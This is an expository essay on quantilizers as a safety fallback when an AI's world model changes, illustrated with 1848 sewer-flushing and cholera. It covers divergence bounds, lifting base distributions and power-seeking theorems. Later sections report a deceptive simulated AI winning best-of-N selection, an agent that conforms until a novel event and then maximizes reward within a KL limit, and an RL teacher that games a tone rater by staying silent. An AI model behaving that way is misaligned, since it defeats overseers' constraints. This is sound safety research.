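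Grouping actions together can lower the largest density ratio between two probability distributions but never raise it. This follows from the "data processing inequality" in information theory, which van Erven and Harremoës (2012) prove for all Rényi divergences in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*. These divergences measure how much two distributions differ, and the one of infinite order is the logarithm of the largest density ratio.

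This is because a group's density ratio is the average of its members' ratios, weighted by their probabilities under D, so it can't exceed the largest of those ratios. In the worst row of the table, one variant has a ratio of 200 and the other 99 have a ratio of 0. A designer with the old list can find out only the average, which is 2.

A coarse check can therefore prove that an agent breaks its limit, but not that it keeps it. If an agent with q = 0.5 flushed five times as often as people do, some variant would have a ratio of at least 5, and the designers would know that the agent had broken its limit of 2. With a ratio of 2, they couldn't tell whether any variant was over the limit. van Erven and Harremoës also prove that designers can get as close as they like to the true largest ratio by dividing the actions into a finite number of well-chosen groups. The theorem doesn't show how to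 choose the groups, and in 1848 nobody had much reason to sort flushes by their distance from an intake.

The same paper explains why copying people's choice of variant is safe. If two distributions differ over the old actions but fill in the details with the same probabilities, the largest ratio between their probabilities stays the same when the details are added. The quantilizer flushes twice as often as people, so it performs each kind of flush twice as often, including the bad kind.

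The inequality is much more encouraging when the designers apply it to the results of actions. The pipes, the tide and the microbes turn each action into results, perhaps partly by chance, which counts as processing in the mathematical sense. So if the agent takes no concrete action more than 1/q times as often as people do, no result becomes more than 1/q times as likely. Suppose the officers' ordinary work fouls an intake in one week out of 50. An AI that chooses each week's work with a 0.1-quantilizer then has at most a one-in-five chance of fouling it in a given week, even if the designers have never heard of intakes or microbes.

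The guarantee requires the world to respond to the AI as it would to a person taking the same action. If householders trusted the AI more than they trusted the officers, a mistaken notice about which pump was safe could kill more people if the AI put it up. When the world does respond the same way, a limit on motor commands also limits their results under any world model, but a limit on descriptions like "flush the drains" doesn't limit the motor commands that carry them out.

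Rényi divergences of finite order, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence (order 1), obey the same inequality. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* considers agents that maximize their score minus a penalty for diverging from the base distribution. With infinite order, the best such agent is a quantilizer. With a finite order, the agent may take some actions far more often than the base distribution does. The Sudoku AI might then solve its puzzles, but with little assurance that it was solving them as a person would.

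### Harms and benefits that cancel

Even if D is a distribution over concrete outputs, a quantilizer may keep the harms of ordinary actions but lose the benefits that offset them, as the AI did when it stopped inspecting houses. Taylor worried that such offsetting could be common, because ordinary actions may have very large good and bad effects through long chains of consequences, often called butterfly effects.

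Suppose an action's hidden cost is the amount by which it is worse than doing nothing, and that half of ordinary actions turn out 1,000 better than doing nothing and half turn out 1,000 worse. The gains and losses average to zero, but k counts only the losses, so it is 500 and the limit for a 0.1-quantilizer is 5,000. That limit is useless, because even the worst possible action has a hidden cost of only 1,000.

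The actual loss depends on whether the ranking is correlated with the effects. If it isn't, the top tenth should contain about as many good actions as bad ones, and they still cancel. If 60 per cent of the top tenth are harmful, the agent loses 200 on average. An agent that can't foresee butterfly effects has no systematic way to favour harmful actions, so the worry is mainly about very capable agents, whose scores may depend on consequences that no person could predict.

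A change of world model can also reveal cancellation on a much smaller scale. Suppose that 50 of the 100 variants of flushing each prevent ten deaths by clearing filth away from houses, and the other 50 each cause ten deaths by fouling the water. The old world model treated flushing as one action with no effect on deaths, so flushing added nothing to k. In the new one, the harmful variants add 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1. Dividing actions more finely can raise the designers' figure for k but never lower it, because harms that benefits used to offset in the average can now count separately.

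Suppose also that the harmful variants shift more filth and so have the best scores. They make up a tenth of D, so a 0.1-quantilizer that ranks the variants separately chooses only them, and each of its actions causes ten deaths. This is within its guarantee, because the bound k/q is 1/0.1 = 10. Yet the officers' flushing, which the quantilizer started from, caused no deaths on balance.

A 0.1-quantilizer that kept the old list would also flush every time. But if it picked each variant as often as people do, it would prevent as many deaths as it caused. This is a reason to leave the details to people even after the AI has learned to tell the variants apart. The drawback is that the AI makes no use of what it has learned, and half of its flushes still foul the water.

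## Translating the base distribution into the new world model

When the town's AI learns about microbes, it can carry its old scores into the new world model fairly easily, but its old probabilities are harder to carry over. Suppose it has a translation map φ that takes each action in the new model to the old action it would have counted as. Flushing a sewer on a rising tide and flushing it on a falling tide both map to "flush the sewers". The AI gives each new action the score of the old action it maps to, so the new utility function is U ∘ φ (apply φ, then U).

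This doesn't work for probabilities. If officers flush 20 per cent of the time and the new model has 100 kinds of flush, looking up the old figure gives each kind 20 per cent, which adds up to 2,000 per cent. The AI has to divide the 20 per cent among the hundred, and φ contains no information about how to do that. It needs a rule that goes the other way, called a lift. A lift gives each new action a some share w(a) of the old action's probability:

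D_new(a) = D_old(φ(a)) × w(a)

The shares within each old action add up to 1. The difficulty is in choosing them.

### De Blanc's two maps

De Blanc meant only to translate utilities, but the method produces maps in both directions, so it also supplies a lift. It applies to finite state models, which have finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent sends a motor symbol, such as "move left". The model then enters a new state, with probabilities that depend on the previous state and the motor symbol, and the agent receives a sensor symbol, with probabilities that depend on the new state. A model consists of one table of transition probabilities for each motor symbol x, written Tˣ, and one table of sensor probabilities, A. The old and new models use the same motor and sensor symbols because de Blanc treats these as fixed features of the agent's body.

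The map φ goes from new states to old ones and can be uncertain, so a new state may correspond to each of two old states with probability 0.5. A second map, φ⁻¹, goes from old states to new ones, though it needn't be a true inverse of φ.

De Blanc wants each model to be able to stand in for the other. To predict the effect of a motor symbol in the new model, the agent should be able to translate its state into the old model, apply the old transition table and translate the result back. The models should also predict similar sensor readings. The best pair of maps is the one that minimizes the total mismatch, measured by KL divergence:

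Σₓ KL(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + KL(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ KL(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + KL(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each sensor term, which makes the matrices the wrong size. This version follows the explanation in the paper's text.)

The method depends only on the structure of the two models, so the states' names don't matter, and two identical models match perfectly. One drawback is that it must translate every new state into some old state. If the old model described the town by its level of miasma, φ will assign a level of miasma to every state of the new model, even though miasma doesn't exist.

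### The corridor

De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

Intuitively, the agent should still go to the right end, though de Blanc allows that it might conceivably stop one step short because the corridor is longer than it expected. De Blanc searched for the maps with a simple program that starts from random values and makes repeated small improvements. It found several solutions. The best of ten runs matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second place with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. The new middle place mapped to the old second or third place, each with probability of about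 one half. As hoped, the translated utility function was 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else.

Suppose the agent also has a base distribution over where to stand, which gives each of the four old places a probability of 0.25. De Blanc doesn't consider this case, but the published φ⁻¹ turns the base distribution into a distribution over five places. The alternative is to discard the old distribution and give the five places equal probabilities.

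| Place | Left end | Second | Middle | Fourth | Right end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old D, translated by φ⁻¹ | 0.254 | 0.179 | 0.138 | 0.179 | 0.250 |
| Fresh uniform D | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

With q = 0.25 and the translated D, the agent always goes to the right end, because it fills the quota by itself. With the fresh D, the right end fills only four fifths of the quota, so the agent goes there 80 per cent of the time and somewhere useless the other 20 per cent.

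If the old D came from watching people, the fresh D is wrong. The agent could always see both ends, so it must have recorded people at the left end a quarter of the time, at the right end a quarter of the time and at neither end half the time. The translated D gives 25.4, 25.0 and 49.6 per cent. The fresh D gives 20, 20 and 60 per cent, which contradicts what the agent saw. Any translated D should closely match the recorded frequencies, since a discovery about the corridor can't change past readings.

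Neither the test nor φ settles how often people stood in each of the three inner places, which look alike. Under φ, the middle place could have any probability from zero to almost one half. The reverse map gives it 0.138, but that map was fitted to help the two models predict each other, not to match counts of where people stood. When translated into the other model and back, the middle place comes back as itself only 28 per cent of the time. De Blanc's observation that this round trip nearly recovers the original state is true of the ends but not of the middle place.

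The corridor is also an easy case, because "the right end" still refers to something in the new model. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too computationally demanding for large models.

### Dividing up an old action

A bad lift weakens the k/q limit. Let h(a) be the share of the old action that people actually devote to variant a, and let w(a) be the share the lift assigns to it. If w(a) is at most r times h(a) for every variant, the lifted distribution gives each action at most r times its true probability. A quantilizer that uses this distribution takes each action at most r/q times as often as people do, so its expected hidden cost is at most r × k/q.

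Suppose officers flush 20 per cent of the time and one flush in 20 is upstream of a water company's intake. Each upstream flush has a hidden cost of 100 and no other action has a hidden cost, so k = 0.2 × 0.05 × 100 = 1. The AI ranks every kind of flush at the top and has q = 0.5, so it performs each kind at twice the frequency given in its list.

| Lift | Upstream flushes in the lifted D | Expected cost |
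|---|---|---|
| Observed human shares | 1% | 2 |
| Even shares, 2 kinds of flush | 10% | 20 |
| Even shares, 20 kinds of flush | 19% | 38 |
| Old ratios kept, shares left open | 0 to 20% | 0 to 40 |

The result of dividing the probability evenly depends on how the new model happens to divide the options, though an even division is the obvious choice when nobody knows the true shares. In the second row, the model has one entry for upstream flushes and one for downstream, while in the third it has one for downstream flushes and a separate upstream entry for each of 19 sewers. The expected cost nearly doubles, although nothing about the sewers or the officers has changed. Unfortunately, a model built to explain cholera could easily have its finest distinctions around the intakes. An even division can also err in the safe direction, for instance if officers did most of their flushing upstream.

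As with the undivided list, designers who checked the AI only against the lifted D would find nothing wrong with it.

When observed human shares are available, they are the best lift because they make r equal to 1, which preserves the original limit. No other lift preserves that limit for every possible set of costs. Shares add up to 1, so a lift that gives one variant too little must give another too much.

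If the AI has detailed records, it doesn't need to estimate the shares. It can treat each recorded job, with its place and hour, as a separate entry and quantilize over the records. The expected cost stays within k/q when averaged over random samples from D, but it can be higher for a town whose records happen to include a rare disaster. The records must also be detailed enough for the AI to repeat the job, which an entry such as "flushed, two hours" is not.

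### Keeping the old ratios

Economists and philosophers have studied a closely related problem, how a person's beliefs should change when they learn of a possibility they had never considered. Ordinary Bayesian learning only rules possibilities out. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) propose a rule for adding them. The probabilities of the old possibilities all shrink by the same factor to make room for the new ones, so if one old possibility was twice as likely as another, it still is.

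One of their examples is much like the flushing of London's sewers. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out. Mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever but had given no probability to a link between them.

Karni and Vierø define a state of the world as a list of what each available act would lead to. Two acts with two possible consequences give four states. If a person discovers a third consequence, there are nine states, and the original four keep their relative probabilities. If the person instead discovers a third act, each old state splits in two, giving eight states, and the total probabilities of the four pairs keep the old ratios. The theorems rest mainly on the assumption that a discovery doesn't change how people rank options that differ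 only in the old possibilities.

This theory is about beliefs, but D can be treated as a belief about what an officer will do next. The rule then implies that when flushing splits into many kinds, their probabilities still add up to 20 per cent. (Karni and Vierø contrast this with a model by Ahn and Ergin, in which dividing an event more finely can change its total probability.) The rule doesn't determine each kind's share, so the last row of the table covers a wide range. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory doesn't predict the probability of newly discovered events, but they consider this no worse than ordinary Bayesianism, which doesn't predict people's initial beliefs.

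In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2020) argues that the rule can't be right in general. In her first example, a guest in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord hears singing in the shower and thinks the singer is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Then it occurs to the guest that there might be another tenant. It seems natural to keep Bob and the landlord equally likely, which makes the singer more likely to be a tenant than the landlord. In her other example, a person believes that a fair coin has a lion on the tails side, then learns that some coins have Stonehenge there instead. Heads and tails should stay at one half each, and only the lion should become less likely.

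The starting probabilities are the same in both examples, so no rule that uses only those probabilities can give both answers. Ratio-keeping applied without restriction gives neither answer. The guest began with the same probability for "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing", and keeping these probabilities equal leaves no probability for the other tenant.

An AI could easily face the same choice. Suppose its list gives flushing and carting 50 per cent each, and its designers assumed that all flushing went into the river. The AI discovers that some crews flush into settling ponds, and assigns 20 per cent to that method. If the old figure for flushing already included the ponds, as in the coin example, carting stays at 50 per cent and river flushing falls to 30. If the ponds are extra work that nobody had counted, as with the extra tenant, carting and river flushing both fall to 40. With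 q = 0.5 and river flushing ranked first, the AI flushes into the river 60 per cent of the time in the first case and 80 per cent in the second.

Mahtani's explanation is that people already have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered, and these attitudes determine the answer. An AI's list of actions may contain no such attitudes, but in this case the AI can look for the answer by finding out how the clerk who kept the records counted the ponds. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, concludes from Mahtani's examples that theorists need an account of how the set of possibilities changes before they can propose a rule for the probabilities. For the AI, this roughly means getting φ right before choosing a lift.

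Steele and Stefánsson point out in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that ratio-keeping also fails when a discovery is evidence about the old possibilities. In one of their examples, a filmgoer with poor French and German wonders whether the local cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy, then realizes that the film's language could be easy or hard. The owner is simple-minded and probably chose something easy, and the filmgoer associates easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely than before. This change in the ratio is not irrational. They conclude that ratio-keeping is useful only where the new possibilities are irrelevant to the comparison between the old ones.

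Whether the discovery about cholera is relevant in this sense depends on what the designers want D to describe. If D describes what officers did in 1848, the ratio of flushing to carting should stay the same, which preserves a deadly habit. If D describes what officers would do if they knew what the AI knows, the discovery matters a great deal, because most of them would presumably stop flushing above the intakes. This second version of D requires predicting how people who never existed would act, perhaps with a model trained on what real officers did.

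### Actions that were not on the list

The AI might now want to close a contaminated pump or tell people to boil their water. If the officers' list did not include these actions, they have zero probability, and a quantilizer will never take them, whatever its q. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* explicitly defines quantilizers so that this holds even for an action that ties with others at the cut-off. Rescaling the list's probabilities doesn't help, because a multiple of zero is still zero. An AI with an outdated list can therefore know how to stop an epidemic and still choose only old measures, such as carting refuse.

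The designers could give a new action some small probability ε and scale the other probabilities down by a factor of 1 − ε. If the new action has a hidden cost of c, the average cost under D becomes (1 − ε)k + εc. Take k = 1, q = 0.1 and ε = 0.01. If the new action ranks first, the AI does it one time in ten, which is an improvement if the action is closing a bad pump. But if it has a hidden cost of 1,000, the average cost rises from 1 to about 11 and the limit from 10 to about 110. The designers can't tell from the officers' experience whether the action is helpful or harmful, because no officer ever did it. They have to base ε on some other source of confidence, such as a person who has examined the proposal.

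Another idea is to include a catch-all entry, "something else", from the beginning. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes sense for beliefs. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that people can usefully assign a probability to possibilities they can't describe. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that the case against catch-alls fails, and that becoming aware of something new means drawing finer distinctions. A more practical objection for a base distribution is that the designers trust D because they know roughly what its actions do, and they don't know this about "something else".

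Some old entries may also have no counterpart in the new model. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended the ratio rule to discoveries that rule out some old possibilities while adding new ones. Suppose the officers' list has an entry "drive off the miasma" with a probability of 20 per cent. If the AI can find out that officers did this by burning tar, it can translate the entry as burning tar. If it can't, it has to drop the entry and divide the other probabilities by 0.8, which raises the limit from k/q to at most k/(0.8q). That increase is small, but if entries like this held 90 per cent of the probability, the limit could rise tenfold.

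### Power-seeking with a uniform base distribution

Spreading probability evenly has a further danger when the entries are outcomes rather than actions. Turner and Tadepalli prove in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution over outcomes tends to favour larger sets of outcomes.

Their simplest illustration uses the video game Pac-Man. Suppose there are three possible endings: a ghost kills Pac-Man, Pac-Man eats a cherry, or Pac-Man eats an apple. With equal base probabilities and q = 0.5, a quantilizer brings about its best ending two thirds of the time and its second best one third of the time. Of the six ways to rank the endings, two put death first, and under those Pac-Man is more likely to die than to survive. Under the other four he is more likely to survive, because two of the three endings leave him alive.

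The general theorem applies when a set of options, B, contains n copies of another set, A. Roughly, this means that swapping outcomes in pairs can turn A into n different parts of B without changing the full set of options. Any utility function's values can be rearranged among the outcomes, and the rearrangements that make the quantilizer favour B outnumber those that make it favour A by at least n to one. In the cases that worry Turner and Tadepalli, B contains outcomes that the agent can reach only by staying active or gaining power, and n may be enormous.

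This result doesn't prove that quantilizers in general seek power. It is based on counting rearrangements of a utility function, and designers don't choose utility functions at random. More importantly, it assumes a uniform base distribution, whereas a quantilizer is supposed to start from what people do. People rarely seize power, and how often they do doesn't depend on how many ways they could.

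A careless lift can bring the problem back, though, by keeping the human base distribution across old actions but making it uniform within each one. Suppose officers spend one per cent of their time on an old action called "improve the water supply". The new world model distinguishes 1,000 outcomes of this action. The water companies stay in charge in ten of them, and the AI runs the waterworks in the other 990. Spreading the action's probability evenly over these outcomes puts 99 per cent of it on the AI running the waterworks, although every officer who worked on the water supply left the companies in charge.

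### Using motor outputs instead

Designers can avoid lifts altogether by defining D over motor outputs such as keystrokes, whose probabilities need no translation when the world model changes.

Defining the base distribution over actions rather than outcomes also makes power-seeking less likely. Turner and Tadepalli note that turning a steering wheel at random is very different from driving to a randomly chosen destination. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game full of deadly traps. An agent that goes to a random screen among those it could reach in 1,000 steps will tend to leave the first room, because far more of those screens lie outside it. Yet DQN, a well-known learning algorithm, doesn't explore well enough to leave the room. Under a distribution over button presses, a difficult destination is only as likely as the presses are to reach it, while a distribution over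 destinations can make it likely however hard it is to reach. Turner and Tadepalli consider an agent that designers can redirect only among actions less worrying than one they can redirect among final outcomes, but also less useful.

The corridor gives an idea of how much less useful it is to quantilize over moves than over places. Suppose the agent starts at the left end and makes four moves, and D treats all 16 left-right sequences as equally likely. In the four-place corridor, two sequences finish at the right end: four moves right, or one move left into the wall followed by three moves right. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 therefore gets there half the time. In the five-place corridor, only the sequence of four moves right reaches the end, so the quantilizer gets there a quarter of the time. The same D works in both corridors, with no shares to choose, and the agent never makes any sequence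 of moves more than four times as often as D does. But an agent that chose among places, and could reliably walk to them, reached the right end at least 80 per cent of the time.

People don't walk at random, so a D based on them would do better, but it matters how the designers record what people do. If they record whole sequences from people in a four-place corridor, the most common may be three moves right and then a stop, which leaves the agent one step short in the longer corridor. If they instead record what people do after each sensor reading, they will find that people keep moving right until they see the end. This works in a corridor of any length because neither the readings nor the moves depend on how many places the agent thinks there are.

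De Blanc leaves open what should happen when the agent's motors or sensors are replaced. If the town gives its AI direct control of new valves that nobody has ever operated, the designers must again invent probabilities. When the hardware is unchanged, defining D over motor outputs also helps with actions missing from the officers' list. An order to close a pump uses the same letters as an order to flush a sewer, so a D over keystrokes can give the pump order a small probability even if no officer has ever sent one. If that probability is one in 1,000, an AI with q = 0.01 that ranks the order first will send it one time in ten.

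## Predicting what people would do in situations nobody has faced

If no officer has ever ordered a pump closed, the probability D gives such an order can only come from a prediction. Designers could train a program on everything the officers wrote to predict their next order from a description of the situation. After the discovery about cholera, the AI would describe the new situation to the program and get a new D. It would then quantilize over the predicted orders as before, without having to translate an old list.

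The k/q limit still holds, but k is now the average harm of the orders the program predicts, not of the orders people give. The two averages are close when the program has data on many similar situations. After a referent failure it has no such data, so they may differ.

The predictions also have to vary. A perfect predictor of one officer would give nearly all the probability to a single order, leaving a quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. Designers can get variety by predicting many officers, or one officer under slightly different conditions, such as with the options listed in a different sequence. But some of the variety in a real program's predictions comes from uncertainty about what officers would do. The program may give an order a probability of two per cent because one officer in fifty would send it, or because its data don't rule out that officers would. A quantilizer treats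 the two cases alike, although an order that no officer would send has no record of being safe.

### Which people to imitate

The officers who believe in miasma are the easiest to predict because they left plenty of records. They would keep flushing the sewers. Their one advantage is that the designers can now investigate the effects of their habits, for instance by comparing deaths after weeks with and without flushing, so the designers no longer have to guess k.

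The program could instead predict what the same officers would do after being told about the discovery. This may change the predictions less than the designers hope, since the Board of Health knew of Snow's theory and rejected it. An accurate program would therefore predict that a typical officer given Snow's pamphlet would carry on flushing. The designers could specify that the officer believes the new theory, but then the program has to generalize from the handful of people who did, none of whom had run a town's sanitation according to it. A newly convinced officer might give much better orders than before, or might close every pump in a district and leave people to drink from the ditches.

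The designers should also fix the wording of the explanation themselves. If the AI can choose among 1,000 equally natural wordings, it can pick the one that leads the predicted officers to give the orders it scores highest. With q at 0.1, some order could then become up to 10,000 times as likely as it would be under a wording picked at random, rather than up to ten times.

The best orders might come from people who don't exist yet, such as an engineer who has spent a career keeping sewage out of drinking water. The program has no records of such a person, so it has to invent one.

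### Asking a language model for a better expert

Jermyn's essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers using a language model to supply the base distribution. The user tells the model in a prompt that it is a good person with a certain task, and asks how it intends to do the task. Most of the answers should resemble what good people would do, though some may resemble what people who only think they are good would do.

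Asking for an "extremely capable" person improves the plans but makes mistakes more dangerous. Jermyn's example is a simulated biologist who invents something very beneficial that also happens to make engineered pandemics more likely. So k can go up even if q stays the same.

Lowering q takes more computation because the agent needs about 1/q samples for each choice. At q = 0.01 it draws about 100 samples to gain 6.6 bits of selection, and at q = 0.001 it draws 1,000 to gain ten. Jermyn expects developers to gain more from a larger model trained for longer. This objection is weaker for a fallback than for a commercial product, since a hundred drafts of each work order would be a small expense for a town during an epidemic.

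A more serious objection is that the best of many samples may come from a simulated deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist, rather than from a simulated biologist more able than any alive or an ordinary one having the best idea of a lifetime. If one sample in 10,000 is from a deceptive AI, a batch of 100 has about a 1% chance of containing one, and a batch of 1,000 has almost a 10% chance. Such a sample could easily get the top score, because its plan would be designed to look good.

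One commenter replies that quantilizers are meant to be safer than direct optimizers, not safer than the model they sample from. That is true, but a fallback also has to improve on plain imitation.

Another commenter suggests training the model on records that include scores and then asking it for behaviour in the top five per cent, which avoids drawing many samples. The town would first have to score its records again, because the current scores measure miasma removed and the top five per cent are the people who flushed the most. The commenter would also add the model's outputs to its training data, so that the standard of ordinary work it learns from gradually improves. Jermyn doesn't find this very reassuring, since a series of small improvements could still lead from an average person to a dangerous AI.

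### When only the AI can work out the answer

An AI that makes a discovery may have the same trouble as the AI that could solve Sudoku puzzles but not in the way people do. Suppose it works out from thousands of death records which of 500 pumps is spreading cholera, a calculation no officer could have done. If one in ten of the orders it predicts officers would give closes a pump, and the officers pick the pump at random, one order in 5,000 closes the right pump. To give that order every time, a quantilizer needs a q of 1/5,000, which raises its limit on expected harm to 5,000 times k. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), a paper on choosing among a language model's samples, says more generally that sampling helps only if the model already gives good responses a reasonable probability.

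The AI could tell the predicted officers which pump it is. Most of them would presumably close it, so q could stay large. But if the officers can't check the calculation, D describes what people do when they take an AI's word for something. An AI that had made a mistake, or that chose its claims for their effect, could get the predicted officers to do great harm. Presenting evidence that an officer could follow, such as a map of the deaths around each pump, is safer, even if it convinces fewer of them.

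### Why a good predictor leaves room for bad behaviour

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that pursues an imperfect reward but must stay close, in KL divergence, to a program that predicts what people the agent can trust would do. Companies train language models in roughly this way. The paper proves that if the program is an ideal Bayesian predictor, staying close to it gives little protection in new situations.

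The predictor starts by considering every computer program that might describe how the officers behave, and each extra bit of length halves a program's initial weight. This is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical ideal of open-minded prediction. For every program that describes ordinary officers, there is another that describes officers who behave ordinarily until some event E and then do whatever gets the highest score. Both make the same predictions until E happens, so no record from before E can count against the program with the switch, and its only disadvantage is its length. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the predictor gives the switch a probability of more than 2^−Δ when E happens.

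A reward-seeking agent can exploit that probability. Let U be its score, and let v be any expected score below the best it could get. The theorem states that when an unprecedented event E happens, some policy π has an expected score above v and satisfies, in bits,

KL(π ‖ ξ) < K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d.

Here ξ is the predictor, K(x) is the length of the shortest program that computes x, and d is a small constant. In K(vξ), vξ is the product of v and the probability that the predictor gave to the history so far. The bound is low because "search for whatever gets the highest score" is a short instruction, no matter how elaborate the resulting plan is.

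The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one remaining grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The agent can also imitate people faithfully for years and save its KL allowance for something new.

A referent failure is such an event. It is easy to describe ("the AI has found for the first time that a word in its goal refers to nothing"), and it happens at the moment the fallback takes over. All the records of human behaviour come from before that moment, so they can't rule out that people would behave very differently afterwards.

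### A teacher who says nothing

No real system performs Solomonoff induction, so Cohen and colleagues also tested a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, which is weak by current standards. The model generated both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. They then trained the teacher with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when an automatic rater rated the student's replies as positive in tone. They limited the teacher's KL divergence from the original model to 10 nats (the unit of KL divergence in natural logarithms) in some runs and 20 in others, totaled over a whole conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

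The trained teacher often said nothing. The student then tended to send an empty reply, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The first few empty turns used much of the teacher's allowed divergence from the original model. Later ones used very little, because the original model predicted more empty turns after seeing several. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more turns into the conversation.

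Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of conversations and preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat teacher 88.7 per cent of the time and to the 10-nat teacher 84.7 per cent of the time. Doubling the length of the conversation without raising the allowance lowered the average divergence per token but did not make the teacher more normal. Empty replies were about as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20.

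An agent with 10 nats can always behave in a way that the original model would in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly responds with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the trained teacher's behaviour differed more from that of real people than from that of the model that predicts them.

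This is good evidence that an agent can steer a predictor into simple behaviour that people don't show while departing only slightly from the predictor's usual output. The experiment doesn't test the claim that high-scoring plans are generally simple, because silence is simple for other reasons. It was also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the teacher had learned too little. The allowances were large compared with a typical quantilizer's, since choosing whole conversations with q = 0.1 uses only 2.3 nats, and 10 nats corresponds to a q of 1/22,000.

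In the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader suggests also applying the KL penalty to summaries of the text, since a silent teacher would look odd in a summary. If the summaries come from the same predictor, this adds nothing unless their limit is tighter than the one on the full text, because summarizing can't increase the divergence. But designers could count how often real teachers stay silent and use that to set a limit that doesn't depend on the predictor's estimates.

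### Limiting the average or limiting every action

A KL limit applies only to an average, so it does little to restrain an agent that follows D 99% of the time and takes a one-in-a-million action the other 1%. The table adds the chi-squared divergence (χ²) to the earlier comparison between that agent and a 0.1-quantilizer. This third measure is the average density ratio over the agent's own actions, minus 1.

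| Agent | KL, in nats | χ² | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1-quantilizer | 2.3 | 9 | 10 |
| Follows D with rare lapses | 0.08 | 100 | 10,000 |

The agent with lapses is much further from D than the quantilizer is, by χ² as well as by the density ratio. If that agent's KL divergence from D were 2.3 nats, the same as the quantilizer's, it could take the one-in-a-million action about a fifth of the time, whereas the quantilizer can take it at most once in 100,000 times.

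A quantilizer is therefore much better protected against the problem that Cohen and colleagues describe, but not immune. Their proof shows that the predictor gives each course of action more than 2^−Δ times the probability that the high-scoring policy gives it. This implies, though the paper doesn't discuss it, that a quantilizer choosing whole courses of action can do as well as that policy once q is 2^−Δ or less, which is about one in a million if Δ is 20 bits. At q = 0.1, the quantilizer can multiply the predictor's probability for the policy by at most ten.

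Ten times may still be too much if the predictor's probability is badly wrong. Suppose real officers never shut off the whole town's water, but the predictor gives this a probability of one in 1,000 because its data include no officers who knew about microbes. If shutting off the water is very harmful, k and the limit rise just as they do when designers add a harmful new action to the list.

Better training may not remove this error. Training penalizes a predictor for assigning low probability to what people do, which keeps KL(people ‖ predictor) small. A predictor that puts one per cent of its probability on things people never do loses only about 0.01 nats. But an agent that does any of those things is infinitely far from people, as measured by either KL(agent ‖ people) or the largest density ratio. As with a bad lift, the harm depends on how far D overstates the probability of an action,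 and ordinary training does not limit that overstatement.

### Chi-squared penalties

Several researchers have proposed replacing the KL penalty with a χ² penalty. Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove that KL is too weak to stop a language model from over-optimizing what it learned from a fixed set of human preferences, and that a nearly identical method with χ² has much stronger guarantees. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* shows why. If scores have a range of R and the penalty strength is β, the density ratio can reach about exp(R/β) under KL but only about R/β under χ². When R/β is 20, these limits are about 485 million under KL and 20 under χ².

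Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove something that the k/q limit doesn't offer, a guaranteed improvement. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base distribution. If gains are in standard deviations, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)) / ρ.

For a quantilizer, χ² is at most 1/q − 1. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and ρ is 0.9. The scores of the top tenth average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, which guarantees a true gain of about 0.5. Those of the top hundredth average 2.67 above the mean, but the formula then gives −1.9, so a gain is no longer guaranteed. After a referent failure, the designers don't know ρ either. The correlation between miasma removed and lives saved may even be negative.

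Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties on five simulated tasks. In one, an agent gives insulin to diabetic patients under a proxy that puts too much weight on saving money. The base policy's true reward was about −73,000, and an unrestrained agent's was −599,000. With either KL or χ², penalizing differences between the agent's doses and the base policy's prevented most of this drop but left the reward slightly below the base policy's. When the penalty also covered differences in the patients' glucose levels, the reward rose to about −49,000 with KL and −48,000 with χ². Slightly smaller doses can add up to a very different glucose level, so in this task the choice of what to compare mattered far more than the choice of divergence.

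In the language-model task, the score was 16.94 with the χ² penalty, 16.81 with the KL penalty, 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 with no penalty. The KL penalty did slightly better in a pandemic simulation. These results favour χ² overall, but by less than the theory might suggest.

### Evidence from best-of-N sampling

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, derive quantilizers without citing Taylor. They look for the rule with the highest score after subtracting a penalty for any probability above M times the language model's own. That rule is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, which in practice picks at random from the best N/M of N responses.

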